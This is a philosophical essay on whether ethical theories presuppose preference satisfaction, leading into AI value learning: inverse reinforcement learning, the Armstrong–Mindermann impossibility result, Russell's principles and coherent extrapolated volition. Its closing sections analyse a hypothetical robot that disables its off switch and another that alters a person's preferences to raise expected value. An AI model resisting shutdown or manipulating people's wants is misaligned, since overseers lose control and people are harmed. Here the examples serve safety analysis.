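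Critics can object that deciding whether a person is a good judge of their own benefit requires some idea of what benefits people. Hausman and McPherson thought that ordinary knowledge, such as that people are better off healthy and with friends, is usually enough. That seems right about the morphine addict, whose purchases are poor evidence of his good on almost any view. It is harder to apply to Jayamma, because whether her acceptance of lower pay is good evidence about her welfare depends partly on how much equal treatment matters to a good life. People who disagree about that will interpret her acceptance differently.

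## Whether every ethical theory presupposes a notion of satisfaction, 1978–2017

Most critics who think that preference satisfaction isn't ethically neutral hold some other ethical theory, and a defender can reply that their theories need a notion of satisfaction too. Suppose a theory consists of the single rule "keep your promises". To follow it, Ruth has to know when she has kept a promise, so she has to understand what it is to meet a demand. The same is true of "maximise happiness", "obey God" and "be brave". Nobody could act on a theory that didn't specify what counts as doing what it requires. So every theory that guides action relies on the idea of a satisfied demand, which we can understand before we know whether the demand concerns promises or happiness. On this argument, all ethical theories share a notion of satisfaction, so using it can't favour one of them over another.

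The argument seems right about demands, but a satisfied demand is different from a satisfied preference. Ruth satisfies the rule against lying by not lying, even if she and everyone she knows would have preferred the lie. When a demand or a preference is satisfied, a description of some state of affairs comes true, but the two have little else in common. An economist who adds up utilities and a programmer who writes a reward function both need more than that. Philosophers have therefore looked for something stronger that all ethical theories share. Some claim that every theory ranks a person's options, others that every theory requires people to take the means to their ends, and others that anyone who acts must value achieving their purposes.

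### Rewriting a theory as a ranking

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarians are the best-known example, and philosophers usually count Kantians and believers in absolute rights as their opponents. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe for turning an opponent's theory into a consequentialist one. We build whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. Philosophers call this "consequentializing" a theory, and Dreier and Douglas Portmore have suggested that it works for every plausible theory. For the recipe to work, the outcome of an act must include everything that would be the case if the person did it, including the act itself. Otherwise a broken promise that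 nobody noticed might make no difference to the outcome.

Suppose Ruth has promised to lend her van to her sister on Saturday. Two friends have each promised to deliver some furniture that day, and both will break their promises unless Ruth lends the van to them instead. According to common-sense morality, Ruth should keep her own promise. But if we rank outcomes by the number of broken promises, she should break it, because one broken promise is better than two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes the usual solution, which is to give each person a separate ranking. Ruth has a special responsibility for her own promises, so they can weigh more heavily in her ranking than other people's do. If each promise she breaks counts as −10 for her, and each one that somebody else breaks counts as −1, we get:

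| | Who breaks a promise | Bystander's ranking | Ruth's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth lends the van to her sister | Both friends | −2 | −2 |
| Ruth lends the van to her friends | Ruth | −1 | −10 |

Ruth should therefore keep her promise, even though the other outcome is better from a bystander's point of view.

These weights fit only a moderate rule. If Ruth could prevent eleven broken promises by breaking her own, her ranking would favour breaking it, because −10 is better than −11. For a rule without exceptions, Dreier proposed making promise-breaking "lexically prior", so that Ruth would first compare how many promises she breaks and consider other things only if there was a tie. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a similar way of rewriting an absolute ban on lying, in which each person gives infinite disvalue to their own lies. Both versions violate von Neumann and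 Morgenstern's continuity axiom, as did the person who wouldn't accept any risk of a killing for £100. So even if every theory is a ranking, some theories have no utility function of the kind that economists use.

The ranking may also differ greatly from what Ruth wants. Portmore ranks outcomes by what a person has most reason to prefer, and Ruth may long to help her friends instead. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* similarly describes the highest-ranked outcome as the one people "ought to prefer to every available alternative". To fill in such a ranking, we have to know what people ought to prefer, and we can't learn that from the definition of preference satisfaction.

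Another difficulty is that common sense often permits more than one act. If Ruth has a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and there is only one aspirin, she may take it or give it away. Ted Sider's "self/other utilitarianism" allows for this by ranking outcomes twice, first by how good they are for everybody and then by how good they are for everybody except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings. Taking the aspirin is better on the first and giving it away is better on the second, so both are permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this as a form of consequentialism, but Brown doesn't, because he thinks there must be a single ranking.

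### Theories that no ranking fits

Brown wanted to find out which theories the recipe can't handle. He defines consequentialism as generously as he thinks the slogan "maximise the good" allows. There must be exactly one ranking of possible worlds, it must be transitive and cover every pair, and in every choice the permissible acts must be the ones that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He then proves that a theory has this form if and only if it meets three conditions:

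- Agent neutrality. If two people face the same options, the same options are permissible for both.
- No moral dilemmas. In every choice, at least one option is permissible.
- Dominance. If x is permissible and y is wrong in some choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

Ruth's rule about promises doesn't meet the condition of agent neutrality. Given a choice between a world where only Ruth breaks a promise and a world where only Carl does, each ought to choose the world where the other does. We could combine their rankings into one list, with entries such as "being Ruth in a world where she keeps her promise" and "being Carl in a world where he breaks his", but many such lists would fit the theory equally well. Nobody ever chooses between one of Ruth's entries and one of Carl's, so we could move all of his above or below hers without changing what either of them ought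 to do. Brown concludes that on such a theory there is no single thing, *the* good, that everyone ought to maximise. This is a good objection to the claim that everybody is secretly a consequentialist, but a weaker objection to the claim that every theory gives each person some ranking.

Moral dilemmas cause more trouble for that weaker claim. Suppose an absolutist thinks that breaking a promise is always wrong, and Ruth has promised the van to two people for the same morning. On this view, everything she can do is wrong. But any complete ranking of a finite number of options has at least one top option, and Brown's consequentialist must call it permissible.

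To show how dominance can fail, Brown uses a "satisficing" theory, one that asks people to do well enough rather than as well as possible. An act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative would. Consider two choices:

| | Well-being | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Option B | 80 | Wrong | Permissible |
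| Option C | 120 | Permissible | Not available |
| Option D | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

In the first choice, the threshold is 96 because option C would produce 120, and B falls short of that threshold. In the second choice, the threshold is 80, which B just reaches. No ranking can fit both choices, because the first requires A to rank above B and the second requires them to rank equally.

Another of Brown's examples resembles the views of economists who followed Robbins. Suppose someone thinks we can't compare one person's well-being with another's, and therefore permits every act unless some alternative is Pareto-superior to it. Three options give Ruth and Carl (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Choosing (1, 0) is wrong, because (2, 0) is better for Ruth and no worse for Carl, while (0, 1) is permissible. But if (2, 0) becomes unavailable, both remaining options are permissible. So (0, 1) would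 have to rank above (1, 0) in the first choice and level with it in the second. A ranking with gaps, in which two options can be neither better, worse nor equal, could solve this. Brown replies that several such rankings would fit the same verdicts, and that the verdicts wouldn't show whether two outcomes were equally good or incomparable.

He considers these failures good news for consequentialists, since a view that agreed with every theory would have no content. He compares "the good" to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed all burning things release. "Combustion releases the thing that combustion releases" is false if there is no such thing, even though it sounds like an empty truth. Likewise, "people ought to maximise the thing that they ought to maximise" is false if there isn't exactly one such thing, so a satisficer can reject it without contradiction.

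### Redescribing the options

We might try to save the claim about rankings by describing the options in more detail. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) discusses this with an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest doesn't take the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium one. If somebody has already taken the big slice, she may not, because the medium slice is now the biggest. No ranking of slices fits both verdicts. But we could distinguish "taking the medium slice while a bigger one is there" from "taking the biggest slice left", and rank the polite act higher.

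This redescription seems reasonable. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out, people care about whether it is polite to take a biscuit, and politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. But redescription has the same problem that Broome found with splitting outcomes. If we may include the whole situation in every option's description, we can construct a ranking to fit any pattern of verdicts. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking only restates the verdicts in a different format.

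Dumuijnck (2007), in *More Formalism at the Price of Less Substance*, applies the same kind of criticism to Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem depends on separability, roughly the idea that we can assess what happens to one person without looking at what happens to others. An egalitarian will object that inequality matters too. A defender can answer by counting inequality as a harm to the individuals who suffer it, then summing across individuals as before. Dumuijnck accepts that the theorem may be compatible with a concern for equality, but only "at the price of becoming futile".

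Dietrich and List prefer to represent a theory by which properties of the options matter in a given situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. For a utilitarian, only total welfare matters, and more outweighs less. For a satisficer, the only property that matters is having at least 80 per cent as much welfare as every alternative. For a strict believer in rights, an option that violates no rights outweighs every option, and an option that violates any right outweighs nothing, so if every option violates a right, none is permissible. This method therefore covers theories that don't fit any ranking. It also records something about why an act is right, whereas telling the guest that the medium slice ranks higher does little to explain why she may take it.

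But this method can become trivial in the same way. If we let any property matter, including "being this slice at this dinner", we can represent any set of verdicts, however absurd. Dietrich and List suggest we may exclude such far-fetched properties. To do that, we have to judge what could plausibly matter in ethics, and people who hold different theories may judge differently.

### Whether a translation reveals a presupposition

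Even if we could rewrite every plausible theory as a ranking of outcomes, it wouldn't follow that the theories had relied on rankings all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks that lying is wrong because God wills that people follow the Ten Commandments. To consequentialize this theory, we rank outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above the others. The verdicts stay the same, but lying is now wrong because it leads to a lower-ranked outcome. God's will no longer explains why it is wrong, so a believer could reasonably say that this isn't her theory.

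We can also translate in the other direction. According to the Kantian principle, an act is right if it shows respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act does so if and only if it maximises pleasure, the result agrees with Bentham's utilitarianism in every case. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that Bentham presupposed a Kantian notion of respect. If matching verdicts were enough to show a presupposition, Bentham and Kant would each presuppose the other.

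In 2011 Dreier defended a different view, that theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. This answers the complaint that the translation changes the explanation, because on Dreier's view the two explanations don't really differ. But it doesn't help the presupposition argument, since measuring in Fahrenheit doesn't presuppose Celsius. Dietrich and List compare the dispute to one in the philosophy of science over whether a theory only has to fit the observations or also has to explain them correctly. They think that anyone who cares about why an act is wrong should want the correct explanation.

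*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown, arguing that the recipe fails even for Kantian and Aristotelian ethics if the result has to be a version of consequentialism with real content. Whether that is right depends partly on how much content we require. Fewer theories have a ranking if we are strict about what counts as one, but if we relax the requirements until every theory fits, we learn nothing about a theory by finding that it fits.

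Rankings can still be useful. Seth Lazar consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to cases where people don't know all the facts. Suppose Ruth has promised to lend her sister the van, but helping somebody on Saturday morning might make her too late to do so. The rule "keep your promises" doesn't specify how large a risk she may take, but she can work it out with numerical weights. To build the ranking, though, we first ask which acts the original theory permits, and then place their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. We can therefore use a ranking to express values we already have, but not to discover or justify them.

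### Means and ends

Perhaps ethical theories share a way of reasoning rather than a ranking. If Ruth has a duty to bring the van to her sister, and the tank is empty, she has to buy petrol. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick argued that every theory of rationality includes it, and that perhaps they share nothing else. People who disagree about everything else can therefore take it for granted, although Nozick didn't think it was the whole of rationality. It is also content-neutral, because Carl needs it to ruin his neighbour as much as Ruth needs it to do her duty.

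Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), observes that most philosophers accept the requirement to take the means to our ends without asking what makes it binding. She argues that a requirement can guide people only if they are able to violate it. Suppose Ruth says she wants a garden but spends the whole spring watching television. If her end is simply whatever she is most inclined to pursue, then her end that spring was watching television, and she took the means to it. On that view she can hardly fail to take the means to her ends. We can say that she failed only if the garden was still her end while she was ignoring it. Korsgaard thinks this makes sense only if Ruth had committed herself to the garden as something she has reason to pursue. She concludes that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles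 about which ends to adopt.

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, disagrees about what it takes to choose an end. People often pursue things they don't think they have good reason to pursue, and they can do it cleverly or stupidly. A man who has sworn to give up smoking and then drives to the shop for cigarettes makes a further mistake if he leaves his wallet at home. Wallace explains this mistake as an inconsistency in belief. Someone who intends to do something must believe it is possible. If the man also believes that buying cigarettes is possible only if he intends to bring his wallet, and he knows he doesn't intend to, his beliefs contradict each other. This explanation doesn't require him to think smoking is worthwhile, and it applies equally to Carl and the bankruptcy.

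Instrumental reasoning can't be a neutral foundation for principles about ends if Korsgaard is right that it depends on them, and even if Wallace is right that it doesn't, it still doesn't supply any. Much of instrumental reasoning is finding out what works. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* classes the question of whether calling in a debt would ruin the neighbour as theoretical, because it concerns what is the case. People need this kind of reasoning to follow an ethical theory, just as they need to be able to count, but neither skill teaches them what is worth valuing.

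### What every agent has to value

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that he could derive a moral principle from the fact that people act for purposes. Hare had started from the meaning of the word "ought", but Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from action itself and so applies even to people who never use moral language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets it out in steps, which we can apply to Carl:

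1. Carl acts voluntarily and for a purpose, so he must regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that he thinks it worth achieving. This is true of a burglar too.
2. Whatever his purposes are, he generally needs freedom and well-being to achieve them. He must therefore regard his own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. So he must hold that he must have them, and that other people should not interfere with his having them.
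4. This is the same as claiming a right to them. At this stage the claim is only prudential, since it protects nobody's interests but his own.
5. His only ground for the claim is that he is an agent with purposes, and his neighbour is one too. So he must accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Here "freedom" means control of one's behaviour through unforced choice. "Well-being" covers life, health, food and shelter. It also covers not losing what one has through theft, slander or broken promises, and having things like education and income that increase what one can do. If Carl ruins his neighbour by spreading lies about the neighbour's business, Carl violates a right that he must claim for himself.

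Strictly, the conclusion is that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights. Gewirth thought this was enough, because the best possible reason to follow a principle is that denying it would be self-contradictory. He also thought his argument avoided Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because it started from value judgements that agents make rather than from facts about what they need. If he was right, we could derive morality from people's purposes, whatever they are.

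The main objection is that Carl can need something without believing that anyone has a duty to let him keep it. A chess player may need her queen to win, and do everything she can to protect it, without thinking that her opponent ought to leave it alone. Gewirth could reply that she can do without winning, while nobody who acts at all can do without freedom and well-being. On his view, an agent who claims no right to them is saying that it would be acceptable to lose them. But Carl may find a loss unacceptable in the sense that he is determined to prevent it, or in the sense that he thinks anyone who causes it does wrong. His need for freedom explains the determination, and a greater need would make him more determined, but it doesn't seem to create a duty for anyone else. In the summary by Gewirth that Toddington quotes, every agent makes a "deontic judgment", a judgement about what people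 must or may do, because freedom and well-being are necessary goods. If the objection is right, the necessity of these goods doesn't by itself lead to that judgement.

The move to other people in step 5 also depends on what "should" means in step 3. Suppose it only means that it would be better for Carl's interests if others didn't interfere with him. Generalising this gives the claim that it would be better for the neighbour's interests if Carl didn't interfere with him. Carl can agree with that and go on spreading lies, just as the chess player can agree that her opponent would be better off if she left his queen alone. If "should" instead means that other people have a duty to Carl, generalising does produce a moral principle, but Gewirth would have had to justify that duty at step 3.

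Beyleveld (1991) defends the argument in a book-length reconstruction that classifies and answers the criticisms. He contends that resistance to the argument comes from misunderstandings of its method and logic. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't make preference satisfaction a neutral standard, because anyone who accepts its conclusion must restrict what Carl may do to get what he wants. Gewirth didn't treat getting what one wants as the measure of a good life. In *Self-Fulfillment* (1998), he distinguished satisfying one's deepest desires from making the best of oneself, since those desires may be unrealistic or immoral.

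### Winning and the quarry

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) explains why ethical content may be hard to derive from such general notions. He discusses philosophers who think that some reasons for acting apply to people whatever they want. These philosophers have to say what the reasons are and defend them. Velleman argues that they can't avoid this by requiring only that a rational person do whatever is rational, because that would be like sending someone to hunt for a thing described only as "the quarry".

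He distinguishes the formal object of an activity from its substantive object. The formal object is a goal that we can state only as the goal of that activity. Winning is the formal object of a competitive game, and the answer is the formal object of a question. The substantive object is a goal that we can describe in other terms, such as checkmate in chess. A game needs both, because if the players knew only that they had to win, they would have nothing in particular to do, and nothing would count as winning. Telling them to play competently wouldn't help, because what counts as competent play depends on what they are trying to achieve. They also couldn't deduce the rule about checkmate from the concept of winning.

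"The best thing to do" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean whatever action good deliberation would select, which is only a formal object. Or it may mean something like the action that contributes most to everyone's welfare, which is a substantive object but needs justification.

The argument that every ethical theory presupposes satisfaction relies on a formal notion of satisfaction. Every theory has conditions under which a person satisfies its demands, just as every game has a way to win. Someone who knows only this doesn't know whether to keep promises or maximise happiness. Satisfying people's *preferences* is a substantive aim. If Ruth wants a garden, a clerk with this aim has something definite to work towards. But a Kantian who rejects the aim hasn't presupposed it, any more than a draughts player has presupposed checkmate. The argument looks convincing largely because we use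 the word "satisfaction" for both meeting a theory's demands and fulfilling people's preferences.

A defender might answer that the theory doesn't need to supply an object, because people supply it when they form preferences. This gives the clerk something to do, but deciding to go by people's wants is already a choice of aim, as with Barry's want-regarding principles.

Formal notions may still exclude some aims. In a footnote, Velleman reads Kant as telling people to act on any consideration except one that couldn't be a reason without contradiction. He compares this to hunting for anything except what couldn't possibly be a quarry, and grants that a formal concept might play this modest role. The requirement that preferences contain no cycles similarly excludes some combinations of preferences.

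Velleman tries to solve this by looking for a substantive aim that everyone who acts must have, using belief as his model. Someone who isn't inclined to believe what seems true about a subject isn't really forming beliefs about it, so evidence gives every believer reasons, whatever else they want. Velleman thinks action also has a "constitutive aim", and that achieving it is what counts as success in action as such. In the 1996 article he identifies this aim roughly with conscious control of what one is doing. This is more definite than "winning", but it is hard to see how it would favour Ruth over Carl, who may be in full conscious control while he buys up his neighbour's debts.

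Telling a machine to satisfy whatever ethics demands gives it only a formal object, much like telling an AI, as in Arbital's example, to compute what is "right". The programmer would still have to decide whether to give the machine rules to follow, a ranking of outcomes, or instructions for finding out what people want.

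## Inferring what people want from what they do, 2000–2019

A programmer who wants a machine to act on people's preferences, but doesn't want to choose those preferences herself, can try to have the machine infer them from behaviour. Samuelson had tried to infer preferences from purchases, but economists who used his method still had to assume something about the buyer's mind. AI researchers tried to infer preferences from whole sequences of actions, and in 2017 two of them proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants.

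### Running reinforcement learning backwards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. The approach is appealing because a machine that pursues Ruth's goals in gardening, instead of copying her actions and mistakes, might do better than she does or garden on a different plot.

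The usual setting has a list of states of the world and a list of actions, with a probability for each result of each action. A policy π gives the action that the person takes in every state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the person takes action a in state s and then follows π. The policy is optimal if and only if

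Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

Any reward function that makes all these inequalities true fits the behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, then every Q is zero and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, whatever the policy is. So a reward of zero fits everything Ruth and Carl do, since someone who wants nothing has no reason to choose one action over another.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the criteria that researchers have used to choose among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which excludes a reward that is zero everywhere. A popular later method assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability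 of choosing an option with value v is proportional to exp(βv), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and Ruth picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, tea is worth about 1 more to her than coffee, because e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73.

This assumption, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, allows for random slips but works badly when people keep making the same mistake. If a smoker who wants to quit buys cigarettes every morning, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that he values them highly.

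### The promise and the cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, treated a person's way of making mistakes as a second unknown, which they called the planner, p. The planner turns a reward function R into a policy π, so p(R) = π, and it includes all the person's biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will. The observer sees only π and has to find both p and R.

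Suppose Ruth promises her doctor on Monday that she won't eat cake, and eats a slice at a party on Friday. At least four pairs fit, if we give a reward of 0 to not promising and to not eating:

| | Reward for promising | Reward for eating cake | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 1 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Weak-willed dieter | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher reward, but eats any food within reach |
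| Perverse cake-hater | −1 | −1 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Promises and then eats, whatever the rewards |

The cake-lover enjoys pleasing her doctor on Monday and eating the cake on Friday. The dieter sincerely makes a promise but fails to keep it. The cake-hater reliably does what she least wants to do.

We could put any numbers in the last row, because the creature of habit ignores them. Armstrong and Mindermann use this argument to prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Every pair of planner and reward function also has a mirror image; the cake-hater, for example, mirrors the cake-lover. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so reversing both a person's wants and her way of pursuing them leaves her behavior the same.

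Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. If she looks miserable on Saturday and says that she shouldn't have eaten the cake, this is more behaviour for each pair to explain. The pair in which she loves cake could explain it if she also enjoys sympathy. The published version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), contrasts this with the older ambiguities, which an observer can reduce by watching someone in enough different environments.

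The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help Ruth. Suppose a robot is catering for her next party. Serving cake is worth 10 if she loves cake and −10 if she hates it, and withholding it is worth −10 and 10 respectively. If she hates cake, serving it is 20 worse than withholding it. Tossing a coin is 10 worse on average than the best choice, whether she loves or hates cake. The robot can't guarantee a smaller average loss, because any change in the odds of serving cake makes the result worse under one of the two hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version: for any policy, the worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause, and observing the person doesn't lower this limit.

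### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The cake-hater seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits their data. We can measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest pairs will usually be absurd ones:

1. Any pair that fits must reproduce Ruth's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
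2. Some absurd pairs add only a few lines to that program. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Another has zero reward and a planner that just outputs the policy.
3. A sensible pair contains more information. It tells us which of Ruth's actions were mistakes and how bad they were, and we can't simply read this off the policy. Its program should therefore be longer.

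Even if a sensible pair were the shortest, its mirror image would need only a couple of extra minus signs. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't change the result.

The third step is an assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann grant that their conclusion would fail if there were a short method for inferring a person's mistakes from their behaviour. There may be one. If Ruth's brain has one part that stores her aims and another that makes plans, the shortest program that predicts her might be divided the same way, and we could read her aims from it.

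But we would still have to know which part stores the aims. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand against Bob and calls. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has better cards. These two Alices run different programs, so looking inside her head could show which she is, but only if we knew that the part we had labelled "estimated chance of winning" really estimated that.

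### Whether the missing assumptions are ethical

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" to distinguish between pairs that produce the same behaviour. Since those pairs predict the same observations, no observation can support one assumption over another. In their example, a contestant at a spelling bee gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and blushes. One normative assumption we might make is that shame is evidence that someone has failed to do what they wanted.

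In Ruth's case, this assumption rules out the cake-lover, because Ruth's misery on Saturday then shows that eating the cake was bad by her own standards. It also rules out the creature of habit, who has no such standards. It doesn't rule out the cake-hater, since she also did something she hates. To rule her out, we have to assume that people generally pursue what they want instead of avoiding it.

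Neither assumption seems to be an ethical one. People who disagree about the value of cake and diets can agree that shame indicates failure. If Grant and Phillips-Brown are right that desiring something involves being disposed to do what you believe will bring it about, a perfectly perverse cake-hater may not be possible. That would follow from what "desire" means, and would apply equally to Carl's desire for the bankruptcy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the person's reward in place of "ought". The comparison is loose, because what Ruth wants is itself a matter of fact.

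In some cases, psychology is almost all we need to infer what people want from what they do. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016) describes a task in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receive the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Almost everyone would say that these children want more treats but can't stop themselves from pointing at the five.

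Psychology is less help when it finds more than one thing that could count as a person's values. Sotala reports that craving and enjoyment are distinct brain processes, and that either can occur without the other. A neuroscientist might establish that Ruth craved the cake but hardly enjoyed it. As a preliminary conjecture, Sotala favors counting mainly what people enjoy, because craving without enjoyment resembles a compulsion. A mountaineer who longs for the summit but enjoys very little of the climb could reasonably object.

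*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal version of the Armstrong–Mindermann argument, describes a machine that repeatedly presses one button until somebody outside presses a switch, then repeatedly presses a different button. Although we know the machine's entire program, the switch might be like coercive brain surgery that stops it from doing what it wants, a release from tiresome obligations, or a change in what gives it pleasure. A reader objected that the machine, like a retractable pen, has no values at all. The author answered that random influences sway many human values in a similar way.

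That objection seems right about the machine, but the same question arises about people. Suppose a woman leaves a strict religious community after a year at university. Her parents think her teachers have overridden her real values, while she thinks her teachers have freed her to act on them. Both sides can agree on everything she has done and felt. Anyone who decides whether her earlier or later self represents what she wants will probably rely on an ethical view about faith and independence.

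Researchers can avoid such questions by considering only a few planners. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues inferred the preferences of simulated people walking between restaurants, some of whom gave in whenever they passed a doughnut shop. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this worked because there were only six possible planners, none of them perverse. Even so, some results showed only that a person either was very erratic or failed to foresee their own temptations.

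### What an observer can recover if the planner is known

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask which reward functions we couldn't tell apart even if we had unlimited data and knew how a person turns rewards into behaviour.

Suppose a person always acts optimally and takes every optimal action at least some of the time. We can then usually rule out zero reward, because someone indifferent to everything would sometimes try everything. But their behavior shows only which actions are best in each state, and many reward functions make the same actions best. We learn more from a noisily rational person, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward they lose by it. If we know β, only two kinds of ambiguity remain.

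One ambiguity is when the reward arrives. We can choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole sequence, we add and subtract each later state's number once, and discounting makes the two cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That term is the same whatever the person does, so it can't affect their choices. An observer therefore may not be able to tell whether Ruth values planting her bulbs or seeing them flower.

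The other concerns chance. Suppose Ruth sows seeds that come up half the time. She might get a reward of 2 if they come up and 0 if they don't, or the reverse, because she likes bare soil. Sowing has an expected reward of 1 either way, so she behaves the same. Now a robot sows for her in a greenhouse where the seeds always come up. Sowing there has an expected reward of 2 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit behavior perfectly in one environment and still give an action any expected reward in another where its outcomes have different probabilities. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, as they do here.

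These ambiguities are harmless if the machine only has to act in the environment where it learned, since any of the remaining rewards will lead it to optimal behaviour there. Observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguities. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely optimal or noisily rational, so in practice the assumed planner will usually be wrong.

In work published in 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn people's values as well as a single reward. They give each step several rewards, one for each value, and model a person's overall reward as a weighted sum of these. Their algorithms learn what each value means in practice, and then how much weight each person gives it. They tested the method on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai. The researchers have to name the relevant values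 at the start, so the method can estimate how much weight a driver gives to each of those values but can't identify any that the researchers left out.

### Russell's principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed building machines on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The programmers don't write in their own ideals. Russell argued that the machine's uncertainty about people's preferences gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

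Suppose a robot has a plan that, on its estimate, has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to Ruth and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Ruth knows which it is and will stop the plan when it is bad, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But if she makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, letting her decide is worth

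0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2,

which is no better than ignoring her. If she makes more mistakes than that, the robot will do better by its own estimate if it disables the switch.

How far the machine defers to Ruth therefore depends on how rational it takes her to be. Her rationality is a fact about her planner, which the machine can't learn from her behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another danger, which is that the robot might change what Ruth wants. Suppose it could make her love stacking bricks while barely interfering with her present aims, which are worth 10 if it leaves her alone and 9.9 if it alters her. The robot gives a 1 per cent chance to the hypothesis that this new love would count as what she truly wants, which would make altering her worth 100. Altering her then has an expected value of 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 10.8, which is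 more than 10, so a robot that maximises expected value would alter her. Uncertainty about preferences doesn't protect her unless the designer also rules out hypotheses on which changing people counts as serving them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which starts from what people would want under better conditions. An example on Arbital applies the idea to one person. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky's version extends this to what people would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments, and had greater self-knowledge and self-control. The machine then acts where the extrapolated wishes of humanity agree.

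Part of the motivation is that any list of values might be mistaken. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a powerful machine, Arbital suggests, they might have told it to promote glorious death in battle. They could have avoided that by asking it to work out what they would have wanted after more thought. But the designer has to decide what counts as better thinking. An argument can change people's minds without being valid, and Arbital mentions the possibility of a rotating spiral pattern that effectively hacks a human brain. The appeal to self-control also raises the cake problem again, because someone has to decide which part of Ruth should control the rest.

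Both designs leave a good deal to the designer:

| | Coherent extrapolated volition | Russell's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | Whether to extrapolate only people alive now, and whether to include children, animals or future people | Whose behaviour to learn from, and how to represent those who can't yet act |
| How to correct them | Which facts and arguments to supply, in what order, and which changes of mind are legitimate | Which planner to assume, and so which actions to treat as mistakes |
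| How to combine them | How much agreement is enough, and what to do when people still disagree | How to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and whether to count malice |

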